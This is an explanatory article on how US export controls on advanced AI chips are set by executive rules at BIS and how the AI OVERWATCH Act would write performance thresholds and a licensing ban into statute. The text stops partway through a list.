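# Writing AI chip export controls into law: how statutes differ from executive rules

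## Export controls on AI chips and who has the power to set them

An export control is a government restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. The United States applies these controls to weapons and to dual-use items, which are civilian products with military uses. Since 2022 it has also applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The executive branch writes nearly all the chip controls as regulations, and it can loosen or withdraw them without a vote in Congress.

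In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress set out to codify export controls on AI chips, which means writing restrictions that exist in executive rules into statute so that the executive alone can no longer repeal them. One of their bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, is included in the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), a local news report from Indiana.

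### AI chips and the reasons for controlling them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally designed for drawing images on a screen. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes two uses for AI chips: training, in which a developer builds an AI model by processing vast datasets, and inference, in which the finished model produces answers for its users. Both take a great deal of computing power, or "compute".

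The official reasons for control are mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warned that enough compute can help a foreign power develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional arms, carry out cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules and decides on licences. (In its latest rules it writes "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the term.)

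Chips are also easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. China has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points out, but compute is scarce and comes from a few firms. Nvidia, Google and Amazon accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67 per cent. TSMC, in Taiwan, does most of the manufacturing, using equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch companies. Chinese factories also make AI chips, but according to Khawam they cannot make as many advanced ones as China's developers want.

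People disagree about how much the controls achieve. The American Action Forum, a think tank, expects them to slow China down but not stop it, because smugglers still get chips through and Chinese developers have built strong models with limited compute. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when the OVERWATCH bill went through committee, argued for selling chips to China because he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Chinese firms to learn to do without them.

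Four products recur in the rules and the bills:

- Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the export limits of its day.
- The Nvidia H200 is far more powerful than the H20, and it became the centre of the argument over sales to China in 2026.
- The MI325X is a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD that BIS treats as equivalent to the H200.
- Blackwell is a newer Nvidia family, whose top chips exceed the H200.

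### Licences, lists and country groups

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. BIS can attach conditions to a licence and later suspend or revoke it. Its authority continues after a chip has been exported, so a company may also need a licence to ship the chip from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or to transfer it to someone else within one foreign country (an in-country transfer).

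The Export Administration Regulations, parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, set out who needs a licence. An exporter begins with the Commerce Control List, where each type of controlled item has its own control number. The number for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security printed the whole entry in February 2025, in a correction to an earlier rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, 3A090.b covers a band below them, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on. The entry contains no brand names and applies to any processor that performs well enough, whether it is a GPU, one of Google's tensor processing units, or a custom chip for a single application. Less powerful chips are exempt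 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

Export controls depend on the destination as much as the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, and the most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* places China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela in D:5, among others. BIS copies the members from the State Department's list, which prevails wherever the two differ. Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules repeatedly name it separately, in the phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5".

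Exporters need a licence for destinations beyond the D:5 countries, under a list that BIS revised in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists the destinations as the D:5 countries; the D:1 and D:4 groups, which BIS keeps for national security and missile technology concerns; and five countries where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand). In those five, customers headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting.

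When an export requires a licence, BIS decides whether to grant it by applying a licence review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts of each application without presuming either answer. Under mandatory denial, they must refuse every application the policy covers.

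A change in review policy can matter a good deal even when the licence requirement stays the same. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point. The new policy did not guarantee approval, and applicants had to meet conditions such as arranging independent testing of the chips in the United States and certifying that their shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of what they shipped to American customers.

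### The two measures of a chip

BIS uses two numbers to describe how powerful a chip is without naming products, since a manufacturer can quickly rename a product. Both the rules and the bills in Congress depend on these numbers.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing power. The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's technical notes is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

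MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate computation takes three numbers and calculates D = A × B + C, and running a neural network consists largely of repeating this step. The factor of 2 reflects the industry practice of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS may match the figure on a manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. If the inputs have different bit lengths, the larger one is used.

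In BIS's example, a chip reaches the TPP threshold of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8) or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16). Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that do many small calculations on the same scale as chips that do fewer large ones. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest TPP counts. Makers must use the figure for dense matrices, which excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

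Performance density relates that power to the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, takes in every logic die that the manufacturer makes with a non-planar transistor process, which in practice means a modern one. Without this second measure, a company could stay below the TPP limit by making smaller chips, and its customer could simply buy more of them. 3A090 combines the two measures as follows:

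| Paragraph | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and a die of 400 square millimetres has a performance density of 6.0, which puts it in the top category, 3A090.a. With the same TPP on a die of 800 square millimetres, its density would be 3.0 and it would fall into 3A090.b.

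These thresholds determine whether a chip is on the list. BIS can set separate thresholds for the review policy, as it did in January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000, which is more than four times the level that puts a chip in 3A090.a. Its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, also had to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and the MI325X are below both limits.

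### From the Constitution to a single licence

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". For exports of dual-use goods Congress has handed most of that power on. The president's authority in this field comes from statutes, as Khawam explains, and Congress has passed four comprehensive ones since 1949. (Some opponents of the AI OVERWATCH Act argue that it intrudes on the president's own power over foreign affairs.)

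The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the statute now in force, became law in August 2018 as part of that year's defense bill. Under its central provision, "the President shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction. The next section assigns the practical work to the Secretary of Commerce, who acts on the president's behalf and in consultation with other departments. The Secretary must keep a list of controlled items, require licences, prohibit unauthorised exports and create exceptions where warranted. Neither provision sets a performance limit for chips, which Congress left to the executive.

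Officials can cite the purposes Congress set for the controls to argue for either a ban or a sale. The executive is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential. It is also to consider the effect on the American economy, protect the country's lead in science and manufacturing, and use unilateral controls sparingly on goods that foreign suppliers sell widely. BIS printed almost the same paragraph on its ECRA authority in February 2025, when it confirmed a worldwide licence requirement for top chips, and in January 2026, when it made the H200 easier to sell to China.

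BIS turns this general authority into rules such as 3A090, and ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to consult the public first. Officials from BIS and other agencies also review each individual company's licence applications, and the Secretary can notify a single firm that it needs a licence to ship something the published rules would otherwise allow.

The chain of legal authority behind a rule does not always show who drafted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the agency's own November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. ECRA names the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy as officials for Commerce to consult, but it covers the Treasury only under the phrase "other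 Federal agencies as appropriate".

### Three meanings of "codifying"

Because Congress delegated the power, it can take part of it back at different points in the chain. People use "codify" for at least three ways of doing this, which leave the executive with very different amounts of freedom.

Congress can copy the content of a rule into law, as it did in April 2024 with the No Technology for Terror Act. BIS already had rules controlling certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Congress wrote a version for Iran into statute and set out which goods it covers, when a seller needs a licence and what is exempt, such as food and medicine. BIS cannot repeal the statute, but the executive branch keeps some discretion over how it applies. The Secretary of Commerce may waive the requirements in the national interest after reporting to Congress, and the statute defines the covered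 technology partly by categories on the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains. The law expires after seven years.

Congress can instead set a procedure and leave the licensing decision to the executive branch. Under ECRA, the Secretaries of State and Commerce must give three congressional committees at least 30 days' notice before the Commerce Department licenses the export of certain militarily useful items to a country whose government supports terrorism. The notice must explain, among other things, why the export serves the national interest and how it is likely to affect the military balance in the region. Once the 30 days have passed, the department may issue the licence. The requirement gives Congress time to object but does not determine whether officials approve the export.

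Finally, Congress can order an agency to write a rule. For example, it requires the Secretary of Commerce to "establish and maintain a list of items" under control, but it did not say that AI chips must be on the list. BIS added the entry that covers them, 3A090, and could rewrite it while still carrying out the order.

The AI OVERWATCH Act shows how imprecise the word "codify" can be. The American Action Forum describes the bill as "codifying limits on high-end chip exports". In the January 2026 version that Khawam analyses, the Commerce Department must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a licence to export the H200 and similar chips to China or another country of concern, and Congress can use that time to try to block the sale. For the most advanced chips, such as the top Blackwell models, the bill requires denial, with no waiver. This goes further than copying the January 2026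 rule into law, since that rule left those chips under a presumption of denial, from which officials could still depart.

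## How the executive makes, changes and withdraws a chip rule

BIS can change a chip control within days because Congress exempted it from most of the procedures that slow other federal agencies. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the executive branch issued a worldwide licensing system and abandoned it, stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China and then allowed them again, made it possible to sell a far more powerful chip there, and extended its controls to computing power that customers rent remotely.

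### Drafting and review inside the government

A chip rule starts as a draft that few people outside the government see. In the summer of 2026, a small group within the administration was working on a rule about remote access to AI chips, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* gave September as the earliest date industry might see the draft. BIS released the finished text in mid-November.

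Other departments usually have a say. ECRA requires the Commerce Department to consult the Defense, State and Energy departments on how to classify an item, if all of them agree that it is important enough. The White House budget office reviews rules classed as "significant", which is how BIS classed the January 2026 rule on the H200. If departments disagree about a licence application, the dispute goes to the interagency Operating Committee for Export Policy, which dates from a 1995 executive order. These reviews can slow a decision, but everyone involved works for the president.

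Before amending the export regulations, the president must also notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee of the proposed change and explain the reasons for it. The provision sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no power to block the change.

### The procedures and court review that ECRA excludes

Most federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), in title 5 of the US Code. An agency making a new rule normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, explains its final choice and waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court can set it aside if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step.

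Nearly all of this falls away for export controls. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which is part of ECRA, excludes the government's work under the act from the following parts of the APA:

- Section 553 contains the duties to give notice, take comments and delay a new rule.
- Sections 554 to 558 govern hearings and decisions in individual cases, including decisions on licences.
- Sections 701 to 706 allow people to challenge an agency in court and set the standards that judges apply.

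The exclusion also covers sections 551 and 559, which contain definitions and general provisions. ECRA makes two exceptions, both concerning penalties, so a company that BIS accuses of a violation keeps some hearing rights.

If BIS refuses a chipmaker a licence, the company therefore cannot ask a court to review under the APA whether the refusal was reasonable. It could still argue that BIS broke the Constitution or exceeded its powers under ECRA, but those claims are much harder to win when the statute is so broad. The exclusion also covers decisions that loosen controls, so someone who thinks BIS was reckless to approve a sale to China has no APA claim either.

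The statute that came before ECRA had the same exemption, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows that it also stated Congress's intent that the government, as far as practicable, publish new controls as proposals and hear from the public before they took effect. Section 4821 has no such statement. Before Congress wrote ECRA, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, had called the exemption unnecessary in its Recommendation 91-2 and urged Congress to repeal it, as a National Academy of Sciences study had also done. Congress kept the exemption in ECRA in 2018.

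### Rules in force at once, and letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often publishes its chip controls as interim final rules. These have legal force from their effective date, which can be the day of publication, and the agency invites comments afterwards. The first big set of chip controls, in October 2022, took this form, as did the revision described in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS may change a rule in response to comments, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

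BIS can also skip the comment period. It filed its H200 rule for publication as a final rule on 13 January 2026, and the rule took effect on 15 January.

A letter can be quicker still, since BIS may impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it. The January 2026 rule also lets BIS disqualify a laboratory that tests chips bound for China. BIS may do this at any time and for any reason, for example by writing to an exporter. Companies that use the laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS they have chosen another.

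Some of the most important decisions of 2025 and 2026 began as announcements, with the legal text following later or not at all:

| Date | Decision | Form |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing for top AI chips (the AI Diffusion Rule) | Interim final rule |
| April 2025 | Ban on H20 sales to China | Announcement |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Announcement |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Announcement |
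| December 2025 | H200 sales to China allowed | Announcement |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents | Final rule |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access; formal end of the Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. The rule set up a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Countries and companies that accepted security conditions could still obtain the large clusters of chips needed to train the best models, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law bulletin.

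The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Certain security requirements for data centres had a compliance date of January 2026. This delay gave the incoming Trump administration time to reconsider. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

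After that announcement, the rule's full text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for about 18 months, while the agency responsible for the rule said it would not apply it. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during this time which parts of the rule were still valid, because some of them restated or strengthened older BIS guidance.

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to its office in another country. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. After BIS disowned the rule, an exporter could reasonably wonder whether the requirement still applied. BIS eventually issued guidance confirming that it did, as *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains.

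BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced the remote-access controls. It removed most of the rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights, but kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide reach of its "foreign direct product" rule for advanced computing, which applies American controls to certain items that foreign factories make with American technology. For the country groups it considers risky, BIS restored the earlier licence requirements.

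The episode offers evidence both for and against codification. BIS dropped a rule that had angered allies without waiting for Congress, which it could not have done if the rule had been a statute. But it also left exporters for a year and a half with regulations that did not match what it planned to enforce.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

Policy on sales to China changed even faster. The Trump administration announced in April 2025 that it would ban sales of Nvidia's H20, and by July it had decided to allow them again. In December 2025 the president also approved sales of the much more powerful H200. Khawam sees these reversals as a break with the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable, since the administration was now using them as a tool of trade policy.

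BIS published the rule that changed the review policy about a month after the president had said that H200 sales could go ahead. The rule applies only to chips that are below its two performance limits and that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Nvidia could not use it to sell China a new chip designed to fit under the limits.

An applicant who wants case-by-case review must also supply several certifications. BIS reviews applications without them under the old presumption of denial. The applicant has to show that the sale to China will not make American customers wait longer for chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. Military and intelligence users, and companies on certain BIS blacklists, must not receive the chips or have remote access to them. The Chinese buyer has to describe how it screens its customers and guards the chips.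 If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also caps the volume of exports, measured in computing power. The total TPP of a chip that the applicant exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total TPP of the same chip that it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The count runs from when the chip first went on sale to American customers to the date of the application. A company that had shipped one million units of a chip in the United States, for example, could send up to 500,000 to China, and the ceiling would rise as it sold more at home. According to Khawam, the cap left room for nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice the number that Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026.

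Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended the conditions and told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" them. Critics doubted that BIS could enforce them. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam cites, pointed out that a buyer can move chips to someone else once they are in China, and that the most likely buyers have documented ties to the military. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, thought that no policy could allow such sales and still protect national security, and he wanted to ban them all. BIS can check some of the conditions by comparing a company's sales figures with its licence applications, and a laboratory can test a chip before it leaves, but neither check shows who is using the chip a year later.

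### The 25 per cent tariff

The new review policy covers only exports from the United States. A company that wants to ship an H200 to China directly from another country still faces a presumption of denial. Since TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, they have to pass through the United States first, where the laboratory tests samples from each batch and the government can charge a tariff.

The 25 per cent tariff applies to covered chips that will end up in China, and the money goes to the US Treasury. It is not part of the January rule. In *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, Loveless (2026) calls it a "25% U.S. cut", which fairly describes how it works for the seller.

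Khawam notes that critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The government can answer that the tariff is an import duty because it collects the money when the chips enter the country. But the charge depends on the chips leaving again for China, so in substance it looks a lot like an export tax. The dispute matters for the licensing policy because the administration claims the revenue as one of the policy's benefits.

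### Chips approved and chips delivered

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, so for most of 2026 nobody outside the government and the companies knew how BIS was applying the new policy. On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in ECRA to publish some of the records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026), or about 26 per cent. The approved total is close to Khawam's estimate of what the volume cap would allow, although the records include AMD chips as well as Nvidia's.

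The approvals cover December 2025 to May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. McGuire called this astonishing and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. But Inquisitr points out that BIS approved some buyers' licences before the Pentagon listed them. The January rule also uses BIS's own definition of a military end user, which is separate from the Pentagon's list.

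An approval only allows a company to ship, and far fewer chips seem to have reached China than were approved. Reuters reported in May 2026 that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 but that none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China at the end of August. Reuters later found that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

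Nvidia's accounts give the best evidence on the total. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter of its financial year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia did not give the number of chips, but at an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 each, it would be between 80,000 and 120,000, or 9 to 14 per cent of the number BIS had approved by May. This estimate is rough because it leaves out AMD and any sales in other quarters.

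By 17 November, when Nvidia announced those results, it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. It also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). BIS had not withdrawn the January rule. Shipments depended on whether Nvidia would sell and whether China would let its companies buy, as well as on the American licence, so the small number of shipments is weak evidence that BIS's conditions were strict.

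### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In January 2009 BIS advised that the export regulations did not cover cloud computing, meaning computing power provided over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could therefore rent one in a data centre in Malaysia.

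Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill in 2025 to close this gap by extending export controls to remote access. The House passed it, but it was still pending in the Senate, along with other chip bills, when BIS addressed the gap in a single interim final rule. BIS put the rule on public display on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

The rule controls the chips, not the rental. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or in Macau. The requirement also covers data centres serving those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

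"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is about 570 chips if each is just under the January rule's limit of 21,000 TPP, or 2,500 chips if each has a TPP of 4,800, the threshold for the top category. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to share their resources, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its customers' work between them. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and how BIS adds sites together to be key issues in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

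The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that owner or operator played no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shopper, because it does not think they pose the same threat.

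The same document added the licence requirement for the five countries with a high risk of diversion. It also tightened the rules for chip factories. They must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the top control category unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is from certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned foreign governments that it would consider import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

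Supporters of tighter controls in Congress welcomed the rule, including John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on competition with China, who called it "an important step" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule is probably the best recent example of an executive agency doing what Congress finds difficult: writing a detailed technical control, bringing it into force within a week and leaving room to adjust the numbers once companies have responded.

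Still, BIS took a long time to act. The gap had existed since at least 2009, and BIS issued the rule during a scandal. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, was under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 and carried out on-site checks with the Singapore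 police in 2025.

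## How a statute defines and bans a chip

If BIS sets a threshold in the wrong place, it can publish a new one within days, but Congress would have to pass another law to change a threshold set by statute. Drafting the AI OVERWATCH Act therefore meant deciding which parts of the definition of a chip to write into the statute and which to leave to BIS.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), which Representative Brian Mast introduced on 18 December 2025, required notice to Congress before BIS licensed advanced chips for China, but it had no category of chips that BIS could never license. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 had such a category. In April, Senator Jim Banks and five senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456. In June, Mast offered the text as an amendment to the defense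 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The clauses below come from the June text, which has the same definitions and thresholds as S. 4456.

The final defense bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Press accounts report two changes to the chip provisions. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the ban on selling China chips as powerful as Blackwell would last "at least 18 months", whereas the June text had no end date. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), published a few days before the text came out, reports that the deal also covers Chinese companies that use chips remotely in foreign data centres. Congress would keep a 30-day window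 to block licences for other advanced chips.

"At least 18 months" could describe either a ban that expires or a threshold lock, a clause that bars the executive from changing the technical limits for a set period. Mast's original bill had an 18-month lock, and the June text had a 24-month lock.

### Covered chips

The Act calls the broader of its two categories "covered integrated circuits". BIS may license these covered chips to a country of concern only after notice to Congress. A chip falls into the category if it meets any one of these conditions:

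- BIS classifies it under 3A090, under 4A090 (computers that contain such chips) or under a related control number.
- It is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to an item with one of those numbers.
- It has a TPP of 4,800 or more.
- It has a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more.
- It has a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more.
- It has a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 or more, or a total of 1,700 or more for the two together.

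The three conditions based on TPP describe the same chips as 3A090.a and 3A090.b combined. This repetition keeps the thresholds in the statute even if BIS loosens 3A090. The statute's reference to 3A090 itself is undated, so chips that BIS later adds to that entry would apparently be covered too. On this reading, BIS can widen the category by rule but cannot narrow it. Read literally, the reference also covers high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, because 3A090.c controls it.

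The bandwidth condition goes further than 3A090. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with the rest of the system, including other chips. A chip that does relatively few calculations per second can still be very useful if it moves data quickly. The H20 is the best-known example.

The Act excludes chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres. BIS has a similar exemption, but only for less powerful chips. The Act's exclusion has no performance limit, so a gaming card with a TPP above 4,800 would be outside the Act, although BIS would still require a licence.

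Unlike Mast's original bill, the Act also excludes central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers. Its drafters may have noticed that server CPUs also move a lot of data, so a limit based on bandwidth alone could catch some of them.

### Restricted chips

"Restricted integrated circuits" are the covered chips that BIS must never license to a country of concern. A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 21 or more.

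A separate clause sets much lower limits for new products. It restricts any chip first marketed for sale after 1 January 2026 that meets one of the three TPP conditions for covered chips: 4,800 at any density, 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Khawam explains the clause as a response to the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit just below the export limits.

For new chips, the lower limits make the higher ones redundant, since any chip that reaches 21,000 also exceeds 4,800. The higher limits matter only for products that were on the market by the start of 2026. BIS can still license the H200 as an older product, but Nvidia could not replace it in China with a new chip of the same power. As older chips go out of production, BIS will have fewer chips it can license. BIS's January 2026 rule has a similar cut-off date, but BIS can move it.

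The phrase "first marketed for sale" is open to interpretation. For example, Nvidia could sell an H200 with different memory under a new name, and the Act does not specify whether that would count as a new chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own rules require applicants to explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, and a laboratory must confirm the figures.

### Five chips against the limits

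The table applies the tests to four real chips and one invented one. Nvidia and AMD publish the real chips' memory bandwidths and their speeds for 8-bit operations on dense matrices. These speeds already include the formula's factor of 2, so TPP is the speed times 8. For the H200, TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and dividing that by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. The die areas for the MI325X and the B200, one of the top Blackwell chips, are estimates.

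| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | about 2,400 | about 8.7 | 6,000 | Covered |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22.5 | 8,000 | Restricted |
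| Invented chip, launched in 2027 | 1,875 | 15,000 | 800 | 18.8 | 4,800 | Restricted |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is too low for the 1,600 limit to apply. Khawam thought the bandwidth limits might still cover it. On the published figures they do, since the chip's memory bandwidth is almost three times the limit.

The two chips that BIS named in its January rule fall just under the restricted limits. AMD's MI325X is 80 points below the limit of 21,000, and the H200 is a little below the density limit of 21. The MI325X also meets the density limit only because the formula counts all twelve of its dies, including four that mainly move data. If the formula counted only the eight that do the calculating, the area would be about 920 square millimetres, the density would be about 23, and the Act would ban the chip.

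The B200 exceeds both limits. It has two large dies, and a version with only one would have a TPP of about 18,000, below the 21,000 limit. But that version would also have half the area, so its density would stay at about 22.5 and it would still be restricted. The density test thus prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the TPP limit by selling half a chip.

The hypothetical chip is slightly weaker than an H200. If it had been on sale in 2025, it would be a covered chip and BIS could license it. But because it comes out in 2027, the limit of 4,800 applies and BIS must refuse a license.

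### Mandatory denial and existing licences

BIS "shall deny all licenses" for restricted chips going to a country of concern. The named countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and the Secretary of State may designate others from the arms-embargo group D:5. The president cannot waive the ban.

The ban's lack of a waiver is unusual even compared with the rules for arms sales. Khawam points out that under the Arms Export Control Act, the president can skip congressional review of a sale by certifying an emergency. Khawam finds the omission defensible because the ban applies only to adversaries, and no plausible emergency would require the United States to send advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

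Khawam is less comfortable with the ban itself. It reflects the threat as Congress saw it at one moment, and it could outlive the reasons for it because repealing a law is hard. He makes a case for giving notice to Congress for the top chips too, which would adapt better to changing circumstances. But a president who wants to allow a sale can veto Congress's objection. Khawam accepts that the notice procedure works best when the executive respects it, and the drafters were dealing with an administration that opposed their policy. Mandatory denial would bind such an administration more firmly than any other part of the Act.

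Three further clauses stop the executive from getting round the licence requirement:

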